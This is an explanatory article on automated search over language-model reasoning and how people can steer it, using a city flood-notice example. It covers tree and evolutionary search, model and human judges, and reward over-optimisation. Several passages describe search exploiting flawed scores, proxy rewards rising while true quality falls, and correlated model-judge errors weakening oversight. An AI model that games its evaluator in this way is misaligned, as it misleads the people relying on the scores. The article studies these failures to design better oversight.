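# Steering automated search over language model reasoning with human feedback

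## How search over model reasoning works and where a person can act

A language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, writes its answer one small piece at a time. In automated search over model outputs, a second program prompts the model for many candidate answers or reasoning steps, obtains a score for each, and uses more computation on the promising ones. This works best when a computer can check the result, such as whether an equation equals 24 or code passes its tests. People can recognise a clear notice or an interesting proof idea, but nobody can write a reliable formula for either. Searching for qualitative goals like these requires human judgement, and whoever builds or runs the search has to decide where to include it.

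For example, a city might want to send households a flood-risk notice that is "clear without being alarming". A search has produced three openings. A puts the figures first, B tells the story of one street in the last flood, and C uses questions and answers. Each draft is a node, which is a partial or complete candidate. A branch is a node and everything developed from it.

### A tree of reasoning steps

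The search repeats four steps. In expansion, the model generates new candidates that continue or modify a node. An evaluator, which may be a program, a model or a person, then scores them. A selection rule picks which node to develop next, and a stopping test determines whether the search continues.

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known form of this loop for language models. Each node holds the problem and the reasoning steps so far. A step, such as a line of arithmetic or a paragraph-long writing plan, should be small enough for the model to produce good and varied options, and large enough for an evaluator to judge where it leads. The model proposes several next steps, either by answering the same prompt repeatedly, which gives variety when steps are long, or by listing options in one reply, which avoids duplicates when steps are short. The same model then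 evaluates the nodes, either by rating each on its own or by comparing several and voting. Yao and colleagues prefer voting when success is hard to score directly, as when judging whether a passage is coherent.

Researchers have tried both breadth-first and depth-first search of the tree. Breadth-first search keeps the best few nodes at each depth. Depth-first search follows the most promising line until the evaluator judges it hopeless, then prunes it (drops that branch) and backs up to try another.

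Their main demonstration used the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. From 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). In May 2023 Yao and colleagues gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, 100 fairly hard puzzles. The model solved 4% when it wrote out its reasoning in a single pass, called chain of thought. Tree search solved 45% when it kept one candidate per level and 74% when it kept five. Much of the gap arose because about 60% of the single-pass attempts had already gone wrong at the first equation, and the model could not go back to revise it.

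The same paper's writing task is closer to the flood notice, but its result is weaker. GPT-4 had to write four paragraphs ending in four given sentences. In the tree version, it drafted five plans, voted for one, wrote five passages from it and voted again. Some of the paper's authors then compared passages without knowing which method had produced each one. They preferred the tree's passage in 41 of 100 pairs and the single-pass one in 21, and found the other 38 about equal. But GPT-4 rated the tree's passages 7.56 out of 10 for coherence, slightly below the 7.67 it gave to passages made by repeatedly revising one ordinary draft.

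### The rule that picks the next branch

A search that keeps only the best few candidates never returns to a branch that starts badly. Monte Carlo tree search, which came out of computer Go, instead keeps running statistics on each node. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe its four phases in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*. The search moves down the tree to a node worth developing (selection), and the model adds new nodes there (expansion). The search then follows a line of reasoning through to estimate its value (simulation) and passes the result back up the tree, updating the value and visit count of every node on the path (backpropagation).

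For the selection phase the usual rule is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". It develops the branch with the highest value of

Q + c·√(ln N / n)

Q is the estimated value of the branch, here the average score of its drafts on a scale from 0 to 1. The lowercase n counts visits to that branch, N counts visits to the parent node, including those to all the competing branches, and ln is the natural logarithm. The builder sets the constant c, which determines how much weight exploration gets. The second term favors branches the search has visited less often. It shrinks with each visit to the branch and grows slowly while the search visits the others.

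Suppose a model has scored the flood notices, with N = 20 and c = 0.5:

| Branch | Q | n | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, figures first | 0.70 | 10 | 0.274 | 0.974 |
| B, story of one street | 0.55 | 5 | 0.387 | 0.937 |
| C, questions and answers | 0.60 | 5 | 0.387 | 0.987 |

The search expands C, although A has the highest score. The margin is small, and with c below about 0.44 the rule would have picked A. If the next draft leaves C's average at 0.60, C's total falls to 0.956, A's rises to 0.976, and the search goes back to A.

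The city's aim enters this calculation only through Q. If the model scores soothing wording above clear wording, more computation will make the notices more soothing. This problem is also well known in mathematics and code. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when scores track correctness only weakly, search exploits flaws in the scores, and extra search can make answers worse.

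### Branches that merge and populations that evolve

In a tree, every node has one parent, so the search cannot combine the figures from A and the street from B in one draft. *Graph of Thoughts* (Besta, Blach and colleagues, 2023) removes that restriction. Its search can generate new nodes from an old one, refine a node repeatedly, merge several nodes into one, and delete nodes that seem unlikely to lead to improvement. Much as in tree search, an evaluator scores the nodes and a ranking step returns the best ones. To sort a long list of digits, for example, the model sorts short pieces separately and then merges them. Besta and colleagues measured sorting quality 62% higher than with Tree of Thoughts, at over 31% lower cost.

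Sorting suits the method well because it divides cleanly into parts. A notice is harder to divide, though a human editor would also try putting A's figures into B's story. The user sets the sequence of operations before the run begins, and Besta and colleagues note that a human may also supply the scores.

An evolutionary search works only with complete answers. It keeps a population of them and selects some as parents of new ones. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) defines evolutionary search over programs as having four parts: a task description with an evaluator that a computer can run, a population or archive of programs, one or more language models that alter or recombine those programs, and a procedure that selects what is used to produce the next generation.

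A prominent example is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. A run starts from a few simple programs. The model rewrites some of the better ones, the evaluator runs and scores the new versions, and the higher scorers become the next parents. Most of the evolved programs were search procedures, each given a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best mathematical object it could. One slow call to the model could therefore lead to millions of quick trials.

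People wrote the evaluator and gave expert advice at the start, and preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve excels when the score changes smoothly enough for hill climbing and sometimes struggles otherwise. A model can mutate and recombine whole flood notices as readily as it can programs, but the city has no such evaluator for them.

### Search around models that reason at length

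Current models try a line of reasoning, check it and back up within one long answer, so part of the search now happens inside the model. *A Fragile Number Sense* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 76% of its Game of 24 puzzles this way, compared with 54% for OpenAI's o3 and 47% for DeepSeek-R1. These puzzles differed from the ones used in 2023, and newer models have since replaced all three of these models. Still, the comparison helps explain the 74% from 2023, which measured what tree search could add to a model that did little searching of its own.

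Explicit search now happens outside the model's own long reasoning, which can still get stuck on a wrong path. One simple remedy is to run the model several times and take the most common answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that this voting raised the model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 79.8% to 86.7%. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that tree search, unlike repeated runs, allows control at intermediate points, before an early decision rules out other paths, though this control does not guarantee recovery from an error.

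Nodes have also become larger. In *TreeFlex*, a system from Meta (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), one node can stand for a whole segment of an agent's work, often many rounds of reading documents or editing code. The model writes a short summary card for each node. In one role, it reads all the cards, picks a node to resume and writes an instruction for what to do there. In its other role, it carries out the instruction with access only to the path that led to that node. The system uses no node scores or fixed selection rule. When both systems were trained from the same 9-billion-parameter model, TreeFlex resolved 54.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software repairs, and FoldAgent resolved 43.3%. FoldAgent folds finished side branches out of its history and keeps no tree of earlier states to return to. TreeFlex's format also suits people, since an official could read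 three cards on the flood notice and answer "resume B, but cut the description of the drowned car" without learning about UCT.

In other systems, each node is an entire program. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a search that uses a method related to UCT and can return to any earlier program when progress stalls. Its scores level off after 300 to 1,000 nodes.

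A more complex search rule does not always produce better results. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, all using GPT-5.4 and the same code editor. The most complex agent, a staged best-first tree search, had a mean improvement of 0.193 on a normalised scale. A greedy agent, which keeps a change only if the measured result improves, had 0.192. The agent that used UCT came last. Greedy search did well where small changes often helped, and broader search did well where improvements were rare. Another agent, which began greedily and branched out only when it stalled, beat all six.

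Those tasks come with a number to improve, and the case for search is weaker without one. *Chain-in-Tree* (2025) reports that tree search often takes 10 to 20 times as long as simpler prompting, and Wei and colleagues conclude in their 2026 survey that on open-ended writing it typically brings marginal gains over a good ordinary answer. A city that lets a model score its notices may therefore use much more computing time for little improvement. However, the survey links large gains to reliable checking of results, and a person may be the most reliable check available for the flood notice.

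### Where a person can act

Interactive evolutionary computation, which goes back to Richard Dawkins's *Blind Watchmaker* program of the 1980s, has a person judge the candidates in an evolutionary search instead of scoring them with a formula, called the fitness function. Takagi (2001), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, defined the field by its reliance on subjective human evaluation and listed uses from music and graphic art to fitting hearing aids. Bontrager, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Interactive Evolution*, used a neural network to generate the candidates. Each round, the user chose which of 20 images to keep, and the program recombined and mutated the inputs behind them and added a few random new ones. Sixteen volunteers tried to recreate a chosen shoe and a chosen face. The shoes tended to come out close, but people usually managed only a few features of the faces.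 The field's standing problem was that people tire after judging relatively few generations.

A user of such a system mainly picked favourites. Search over language gives people more ways to intervene, because they can read and rewrite the nodes, and the aim is also text. Each entry in the table starts from the original position, in which the search is about to expand C.

| Where the person acts | On the flood notice | What the search does next |
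|---|---|---|
| The stated aim | An official adds: "a reader knows within a minute what to do tonight" | The model drafts to the new aim, and the evaluator must score A, B and C again |
| A new or edited node | An official writes branch D, a checklist, which scores 0.50 on its first visit | D's total is 1.372, so the search expands D |
| A score | A resident's reaction lifts B from 0.55 to 0.65 | B's total is 1.037, so the search expands B |
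| A choice between nodes | An official orders one expansion of B and leaves the scores alone | The search expands B once, then returns to C |
| A pruned branch | An official drops C as too long for a single page | The search expands A, at 0.974 against 0.937 for B |
| The stopping decision | An official ends the run now | The city gets the best draft so far, probably from A, and C stays undeveloped |

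Changing the aim has the widest effect, because it alters both what the model writes and what the evaluator rewards. *ThetaEvolve* (2025), citing the AlphaEvolve experiments, notes that advice in the prompt can significantly change how good a run's final result is. But all earlier scores were measured against the old aim, so a search that keeps them will continue to favour drafts that suited it.

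Choosing B and raising B's score look alike on screen, but raising the score affects the search for longer. Choosing B orders only one expansion. If the new draft is no better than its siblings, B's total then drops to 0.906 and C leads again with 0.990. A raised score stays in B's average and keeps drawing computation to B until poorer drafts bring the average down. A user who clicks "develop this one" may well expect the search to keep favoring B, when the click orders just one new draft.

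The search visits a branch written by a person early, almost regardless of its score, because the branch's bonus is 0.872 after one visit. By the fifth visit the bonus has fallen to about 0.40, and further visits to D depend mainly on the evaluator's score. If the evaluator scores checklists too low, the search will gradually stop visiting the official's branch, even though nobody rejected it.

Pruning is the hardest of these acts to undo, and model evaluators sometimes do it badly. In Yao and colleagues' crossword experiment, GPT-4 judged some rare but correct words impossible and cut off branches that held the solution. Without pruning, the search found the right answer in 4 of 20 puzzles, including three that the pruning version could not solve within its limit of 100 steps. Yet pruning helped overall, raising the share of correct words from 41.5% to 60%. It therefore makes sense to keep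 pruning but record the removed branches, so that a person can restore one.

Deciding when to stop a search is harder when the task has no right answer. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) separates the goal test, which determines whether a candidate counts as a solution, from the evaluator, which only estimates how promising it is. In open-ended writing, the goal test is often a threshold on a quality score, and the same draft may score differently from one evaluation to the next. If the city stopped at the first notice scoring above 0.75, a lucky rating could end the search. A person reading the drafts can accept draft A at 0.70 because the river is rising, or reject all three drafts because none of them gives a telephone number.

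### Steering, training and oversight

Every act in the table steers the current search without changing the model. In their 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues distinguish search from reinforcement learning by how each uses the reward. In search, a score guides work on one problem and then has no further effect. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs, the score changes the model's parameters and so its behaviour on later problems.

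If the official gives B a higher score, this changes the flood notice without changing the model. Steering therefore does not put the model's other abilities at risk, but the official will have to make the same point again for next summer's heatwave notice unless someone saves it, either as a line in the prompt or as data for a preference model, a statistical model that predicts a person's judgements.

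Search and training can overlap. Developers can train a model on the best lines of reasoning that a search has found, so a person's choices during the search also shape the model. Some hybrid systems train the model during the search itself. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts AlphaEvolve, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged, with TTT-Discover, which adapts them to the single problem being solved. Anyone who gives feedback to such a system should know whether it changes the model's parameters.

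Oversight, unlike steering, is meant to catch and stop unacceptable actions or results. Suppose a draft in branch C answers "Is Mill Lane safe?" with a calm, clear "yes", but Mill Lane floods. The draft may well score 0.90 for being clear without being alarming. An official can skip most nodes and still steer usefully, but oversight requires seeing every notice that could reach a household.

A low score does that job poorly. If the official lowers C's score to 0.20 and the other averages stay the same, UCT's bonus will cause the search to expand C again after roughly 500 total visits. A draft that survives the search isn't necessarily sound either. Sharon observes that without a formal criterion, pruning removes the lower-ranked branches, which may not be the invalid ones. The city therefore needs a veto that overrides any score, applied to the finished notice before anyone sends it. If an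 agent runs code or sends messages while it searches, a check at the end comes too late, so the veto has to apply before each action that could do harm.

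## Choosing between a program, a model and a person as judge

The builder of a search must first decide whether a program can check the result, a model can judge it well enough, or a person must do it. The flood notice needs a mixture of these. A program can confirm that a draft gives a telephone number and fits on one page, but it cannot check whether a worried reader will follow the instructions. A model can rate that within seconds, but the city won't know how reliable the ratings are until someone compares them with residents' opinions.

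### What each judge costs and what it misses

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* compares code, models and people as graders. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) report prices and times in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They asked several models for 5,003 verdicts, each judging one text on one criterion. The texts were essays, chatbot replies and other material that people had already rated. The prices and times below are for three inexpensive general-purpose models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

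| | Program | Model | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Almost nothing per check, once someone has written it | 0.04 to 0.4 US cents per verdict | A minute or more of paid time per draft |
| Speed | Usually under a second | 5,003 verdicts in 14 to 105 minutes | 100 short drafts in about two hours, 10,000 in about five working weeks |
| Consistency | Identical on every run | Varies somewhat between runs | One rater matched the average of the others in 51% to 73% of cases, depending on the material |
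| Typical misses | Whatever the code does not test, and good answers in an unexpected form | Faults that other models also overlook, and facts it cannot look up | Whatever lies outside the person's expertise, and every draft there was no time to read |

A program can fail good work or give bad work a high score. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that Claude Opus 4.5 failed because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, which gave the customer a better result than the expected answer. *CytoCoScientist* (Huo, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes a biology research agent that had to reject a higher-scoring method for predicting cancer survival because its predictions were badly calibrated. Similarly, a city that scored its notices with a reading-ease formula would give "Stay calm. All is well." a high score, even though it tells residents very little.

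How well a model judges depends heavily on the material. On learner essays, the three general-purpose models gave the same mark as the human raters in only 14% to 30% of cases, compared with 51% for a single human rater. On single turns of dialogue, they reached 58% to 61%, compared with 64% for a person.

Rao and Callison-Burch also tested decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. One of them, Jev, judged the whole set in 29 seconds for about six cents. It was significantly less accurate than a general-purpose model in only 4 of 27 comparisons. At that speed and price, a search could run such a judge on every node. The drawback is that the search would have no criticism to pass back to the model that writes the drafts.

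### How search magnifies a judge's errors

Suppose the search produces 100 notices whose true quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The judge's score for each notice is its true quality plus an independent error drawn from the same bell curve. The scores then have a variance of 2, or a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard bell curve is 2.51 on average, so the top-scoring notice has an expected score of 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5.

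Only part of that 3.5 is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the real share as

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

which is one half here. The winner's expected true quality is therefore about 1.8, while a perfect judge would have found a notice worth 2.5. On a notice picked at random the judge's error averages zero. On the winner it averages 1.8, because choosing the top score also chooses notices that the judge happened to overrate.

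The same arithmetic shows what the city gets for more drafts or more careful judging:

| What the city does | Winner's score | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 100 drafts, one rating each | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 400 drafts, one rating each | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 drafts, one rating each | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 100 drafts, average of four independent ratings | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 100 drafts, average of four ratings that share 80% of their error variance | 3.4 | 1.8 |
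| 100 drafts, one rating each, then a person picks from the top ten without error | n/a | 2.4 |

Rating 100 drafts four times each, independently, takes as many judgements as rating 400 drafts once, but it gives a slightly better winner and requires 300 fewer drafts. Extra ratings have a limit, which Wei and colleagues describe for search in general in their 2025 survey. A better-informed guide shortens the search, but computing it may take more work than it saves. Averaging also fails almost completely when the judges make the same mistakes. The last row is the most encouraging, because it shows that a mediocre judge can still narrow a large field if a much better one makes the final choice.

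### When more search makes the answer worse

In this example, extra drafts always raise true quality, but by less than the scores suggest. Gao and colleagues show that this must happen when the errors are independent of quality and follow a bell curve. Their experiments gave worse results, so at least one of those assumptions must be false for real judges.

Those experiments, from 2022, are now history, but they set the terms for later work on over-optimisation, in which the score from a proxy keeps rising while true quality falls. Human labels cost too much to collect in the numbers required. A large reward model, trained to predict which of two answers people prefer, therefore played the part of the people, and smaller reward models learned from its choices. The researchers picked the best of n answers according to a small model and recorded the large model's score for the winner. That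 score followed the curve

R = d(α − βd), with d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones, and α and β depend on the judge. The true score rises until d = α/(2β) and then declines. If β were a quarter of α, the peak would come at about 150 candidates. Since d grows slowly, from 1.9 at 100 candidates to 3.2 at 60,000, the decline can be easy to miss in a small trial. Training on more comparisons gave better results, but the small models did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000.

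More recent reward models show the same rise and fall. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, let a reward model choose among up to 512 answers from a small Llama model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at 512 candidates. On a set of harder reasoning problems, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. With more candidates, the chosen answer is more likely to be unlike those the reward model was trained on.

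Their remedy subtracts a penalty for unfamiliar answers from the reward model's score. A second network learns to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers, and a large prediction error marks an answer as atypical. With the penalty, accuracy on GSM8K at 512 candidates was 81.1%. On the harder set, the penalty alone reached 22.1%, compared with 11.0% for the penalty and reward model together, so the reward model lowered accuracy there. The penalty is a drawback for qualitative search, because it lowers the scores of the unusual answers that someone looking for an interesting proof idea wants.

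*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how much search a given amount of feedback can support. In its theory, the achievable gain in true quality grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Five hundred times as many comparisons would raise this limit by a little under 40%, if all of them are relevant to the task. The theory also implies that the number of candidates worth generating grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons behind the score. The authors tested the theory with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of people. The predicted curve fitted very well, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. With either curve, returns diminish steeply, much as in the example above, in which a noisy judge picks from a bell curve.

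Bad pruning also hurts tree search, as in the crossword experiment. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that search guided by a learned checker beat plain repeated sampling on small budgets but lost to it on large ones because of bad pruning. Even without a tree, a weak judge limits the gains from extra computation. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that picking answers by vote or by reward model stopped improving before 100 samples, although nearly every problem had a correct answer among the samples.

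### Evolution with a model as the only judge

In *Evolution without an Oracle*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) nevertheless had a model do all the judging in an evolutionary search. Their system, MADE, tries to make the judge more consistent by asking it small questions. One model splits the request into yes-or-no requirements, such as "is the chart a scatter plot?". A second model writes four candidates. If the candidates are code, the system runs them and drops those that fail. The judge then marks each requirement yes or no and notes what is wrong.

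A candidate's fitness is the share of requirements it meets. The best candidate passes unchanged into the next round, the top half become parents, and the writing model revises the parents to address the judge's criticism. Each run had three rounds, with GPT-4.1-nano as the writer and GPT-4o, a stronger model, as the judge.

| Benchmark | Comparison | MADE |
|---|---|---|
| DevAI, building AI software | 39.9% of requirements met, by the best rival agent | 61.9% |
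| InfoBench hard set, instructions with many constraints | 72% of answers meeting every constraint, in one attempt | 95% |
| BigGen, reasoning, planning and other abilities | 4.28 out of 5, in one attempt | 4.90 |
| MatPlotBench, drawing charts with code | 46.2 out of 100, in one attempt by GPT-4.1-mini | 59.9 |

On DevAI, the best of the four initial candidates already met 48.5% of the requirements, so evolution added about 13 points. MADE cost $0.28 per task, against $3.92 for GPT-Pilot. But it fully completed only one of the 55 tasks (1.8%), compared with three for GPT-Pilot (5.5%) and two for MADE before evolution (3.6%). These counts are too small to rank the systems, but they show that a candidate can get most of the yes marks without being finished software.

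When the system passed on only the judge's scores, without its written criticism, the result on MatPlotBench fell from 59.9 to 54.3. Some of the gain may therefore come from a stronger model's criticism improving a weaker model's output, and a single attempt without help is a weak baseline.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the judge was stable. Its repeated scores on charts with added visual noise agreed closely (0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect), though agreement was lowest for poor work. But a judge that always underrates checklists would also pass this test. On BigGen and MatPlotBench, the model that guided the search as judge also gave the final scores, so some of the improvement may be like the gap between 3.5 and 1.8. The experiment shows that evolution can raise a model judge's ratings on tasks with no computable score, but the paper reports no human ratings, so whether a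 person would prefer the results is still open.

### A tournament of scientific hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist works on a harder kind of qualitative aim, a research hypothesis that is new, plausible and testable. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a set of agents, all of them copies of Google's Gemini with different instructions:

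1. A generation agent reads the literature and proposes hypotheses.
2. A reflection agent reviews them for correctness, novelty and safety, with a web search for those that pass a first look.
3. A ranking agent runs a tournament. Each new hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1200, on a system borrowed from chess, and gains or loses points in matches. Lower-ranked hypotheses get a single quick comparison. For the leaders, the model simulates a debate between scientists over several turns and then names a winner.
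4. An evolution agent combines, simplifies or repairs the leading hypotheses. The results enter as new competitors and never overwrite the originals.
5. A meta-review agent looks for recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' prompts for the next round.

A proximity agent measures how similar the hypotheses are, so that similar ones are compared with each other more often. A supervisor agent divides the computing time among the agents.

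Scientists can give input at almost every stage. They write the goal and its constraints, and can revise the goal after seeing early results. They can review individual hypotheses, enter their own in the tournament, and make the final selection. In a study of leukaemia drugs, an expert took less than an hour to write the goal and about three hours to review the results.

Elo ratings are useful only if higher-rated hypotheses tend to be better. Gottweis and colleagues tested this on GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. They entered each question as a research goal, grouped the system's answers into bands of 50 Elo points and counted the correct answers in each band. Accuracy tended to rise with the rating, and the top-rated answer was correct on 78.4% of the questions. This is good evidence that the tournament can identify correct answers, but weaker evidence that it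 can judge novelty or importance, which have no answer key.

Two smaller tests show where a model judge needs help. With a plain comparison prompt, the ranking agent tended to favour whichever hypothesis came second, and the debate format nearly removed this bias. Debate can't help a model recognise an old idea it has never read, but web search can. The reflection agent rated ideas from published papers 6.1 out of 10 for novelty without web search and 2.4 with it.

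Seven biomedical experts wrote 15 research goals, each with their own best guess at an answer. When Co-Scientist used those guesses as starting points, their ratings at first improved about as fast as those of its own ideas and later overtook them. This suggests that an expert's early idea is more useful to a search than its first score indicates. Gottweis and colleagues call the finding preliminary. The only measure was the system's own Elo rating, which also steered the search, so there was no independent check on whether the experts' guesses had helped.

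There is less independent evidence. On 11 of the goals, the experts ranked outputs from four systems without knowing which system had produced each one. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but a system picked at random would average 2.5. The laboratory results are more impressive. Oncologists picked five leukaemia drugs from the system's top thirty suggestions, and three of them inhibited the cancer cells. So did one of three further suggestions that had no earlier evidence behind them. Those hits reflect selection by both the tournament and the oncologists. Huo and colleagues cite earlier research in which higher-ranked ideas did not reliably do better when carried out.

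### Many model judges, one blind spot

The main reason to use a model as judge is that it can make far more comparisons than people can. A tournament like Co-Scientist's needs so many that they would take scientists months, which no laboratory would agree to. People also get tired and disagree with one another, and on some material a model matches the human consensus about as often as another person would. Rao and Callison-Burch found that most of their model judges gave lower scores than people did, but a search only needs drafts ranked in the right order, so a judge that is equally harsh on every draft does no harm.

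The main objection is that the models tend to be wrong on the same cases. On every set of graded ratings, the models agreed with one another more than with the human labels. When Jev was confident and wrong, the general-purpose models repeated its answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. The models' shared harshness, or noise in the human labels, may explain part of this. But passing Jev's doubtful cases to a second model never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, and more expensive models made the same mistakes.

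Using better models may not fix this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap most among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as their capability rises. A city that has four current models rate its notice may therefore get results close to those in the table row where four ratings bring almost no improvement.

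The city can't count on disagreement as a warning either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) looks for errors through contradictions between a model's answers, and finds that this method can't detect a shared error that is self-consistent. If all four models rate "there is no need to worry" as reassuring, they will agree however the question is worded. Only someone whose kitchen flooded last year is likely to object. A panel of officials might overlook the same thing, so a human judge is useful only if the person has relevant knowledge that the models lack.

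### A procedure for choosing the judge

The following order puts the cheap checks first and uses people's time where it does most good.

1. **Give the program everything it can settle.** For the notice, that includes length, the telephone number and whether each street it calls safe is outside the flood zone on the city's map. A failed check, like the city's veto, overrides any score. If a program can check the whole aim, no other judge is needed, apart from a look at the winners to see that they passed for the right reasons.

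2. **See whether people agree.** Two people who know the readers judge the same drafts separately. Twenty to fifty is a reasonable start, the number of cases Anthropic suggests for a first test set. If the two often disagree about which draft is better, the aim is too vague for any judge and needs rewriting before the search begins.

3. **Test the model on those same drafts.** It should agree with the two people about as often as they agree with each other. It should also beat a rule that ignores the text: on one set of chatbot replies, giving every reply the same mark matched the human labels 60% of the time, better than all three general-purpose models. The sample needs to include top scorers from a short trial search, since a search will choose from drafts like those. Someone should read the cases in which the model was confident and wrong.

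4. **Match the size of the search to the judge.** If the model passes, it can score every draft and a person can choose from the best ten or so. If it fails, a person has to judge, and the search should produce dozens of drafts instead of thousands. A model that fails may still be useful for writing criticism.

5. **Increase the number of drafts in steps.** At 10, 100 and 1,000 drafts, a person compares the winners without knowing which is which. If the model's score keeps rising and the person no longer prefers the newer winner, the search has got all it can from that judge. More computation will not help until the judge improves.

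## Turning a vague aim into criteria the search can use

If two people who know the readers disagree about the sample notices, it is probably because nobody has said what "clear without being alarming" means. Asking the official who wrote the phrase may not help, because the official may not know yet. Reading drafts can reveal requirements that nobody had thought to list. For example, the official may think of households without a car only after reading ten drafts and noticing that most of them tell residents to drive to higher ground.

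To deal with this, the city can either run a small search, read the results and correct the aim, or have a model ask the official structured questions before the search begins.

### Why people seldom know the whole aim

*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for the way people's standards change as they judge. Nine practitioners who had built language-model products wrote automatic checks for a model that picked out well-known names from tweets. They needed criteria to grade the outputs but could only work out those criteria by grading. Some added a criterion when they met a new kind of mistake, while others reinterpreted an existing one. Two participants at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but later required only that most entries be proper nouns.

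Two people meant different things even by a rule against hashtags. If a tweet mentioned Nike only as #Nike, one wanted the model to leave Nike out altogether, while the other wanted it to keep the name and drop the symbol. Both got the same check, which looked for the hash character and so suited only the second person.

The same paper compares a tool that let people choose the criteria with a fully automatic one. On product descriptions, the first tool caught 73% of the bad outputs with four checks, while the automatic tool caught 49% with nine. On medical transcripts, each caught 33%, though the automatic tool again used more checks. These results cover only two tasks, and each tool also rejected 39% of the good product descriptions.

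Drift doesn't always improve the criteria. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asks whether people who revise their criteria are discovering what they want or overfitting to the outputs in front of them. After its participants began reviewing outputs, some themes appeared less often in their criteria. For example, an official who reads ten drafts about driving may write three rules about cars and forget about people in basement flats. It makes sense to test the revised criteria on drafts the official didn't read while revising.

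Asking people directly what they want often fails too. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) gives the example of someone who requests an essay with "a unique tone" but can't say which tone. The person realises that the essay should be revealing but restrained only after reading one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant. Kim and colleagues instructed two small models to help simulated users find out what they wanted. The Llama model mainly asked clarifying questions, which the users could not answer, and it uncovered fewer of their preferences than it had without the instruction. The Qwen model offered concrete options and did at least as well as it had without the instruction.

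That result partly follows from the design, since the simulated users could not state any preference that the conversation had not yet brought up. The test with 75 real people was less decisive. Of those who used a model trained to offer options at the right moments, 84% rated the conversation 8 or more out of 10, compared with 80% for the ordinary model. With about 25 people in each group, the difference is one person. More usefully, the test found a real reversal of preference in only 4 of the 75 conversations. People mostly made their aims more specific, so an early list of criteria is likely to be incomplete but still worth having.

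Another approach is to have a model propose the criteria. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) describes Attune, a system in which a model compares items in pairs, works out which features separate the high scorers from the low ones, and shows the user the resulting rules to edit. Twelve practitioners had tried an earlier version, which they could correct only through chat. One complained, "I don't know how to phrase this". Another found that the scores changed even though the prompt had not.

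### Learning the aim by running the search

The fullest account of people learning an aim this way comes from mathematics. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave 11 mathematicians access to AlphaEvolve for three months to work on research problems they chose. The participants, some of whom rarely wrote code, set up more than 2,300 experiments.

An AlphaEvolve user supplies three artefacts:

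1. **A problem statement** in ordinary language, which goes into the model's prompt.
2. **An initial program**, usually a naive solution, which the model then starts to alter.
3. **An evaluation function**, which scores every candidate. AlphaEvolve cannot modify it.

In the new interface, the mathematician types a description and an assistant model drafts all three. Most participants wrote only a light description. One deliberately didn't think for long, because it seemed easier to correct the assistant's guess. The assistant's prompt also includes lessons from experienced users. For example, it steers the mathematician towards asking for a time-limited search program, which worked better on one sphere-packing problem than asking for the arrangement itself.

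Before starting a full run, which may take days and thousands of model calls, the user does a small test run. It runs the initial program and the evaluation function once in a sandbox, isolated from other systems, and shows the user the scores and a picture of the resulting object. A critique agent, a model with a list of known ways to cheat, also reads the set-up and points out weaknesses. Participants relied heavily on this stage and repeated it many times.

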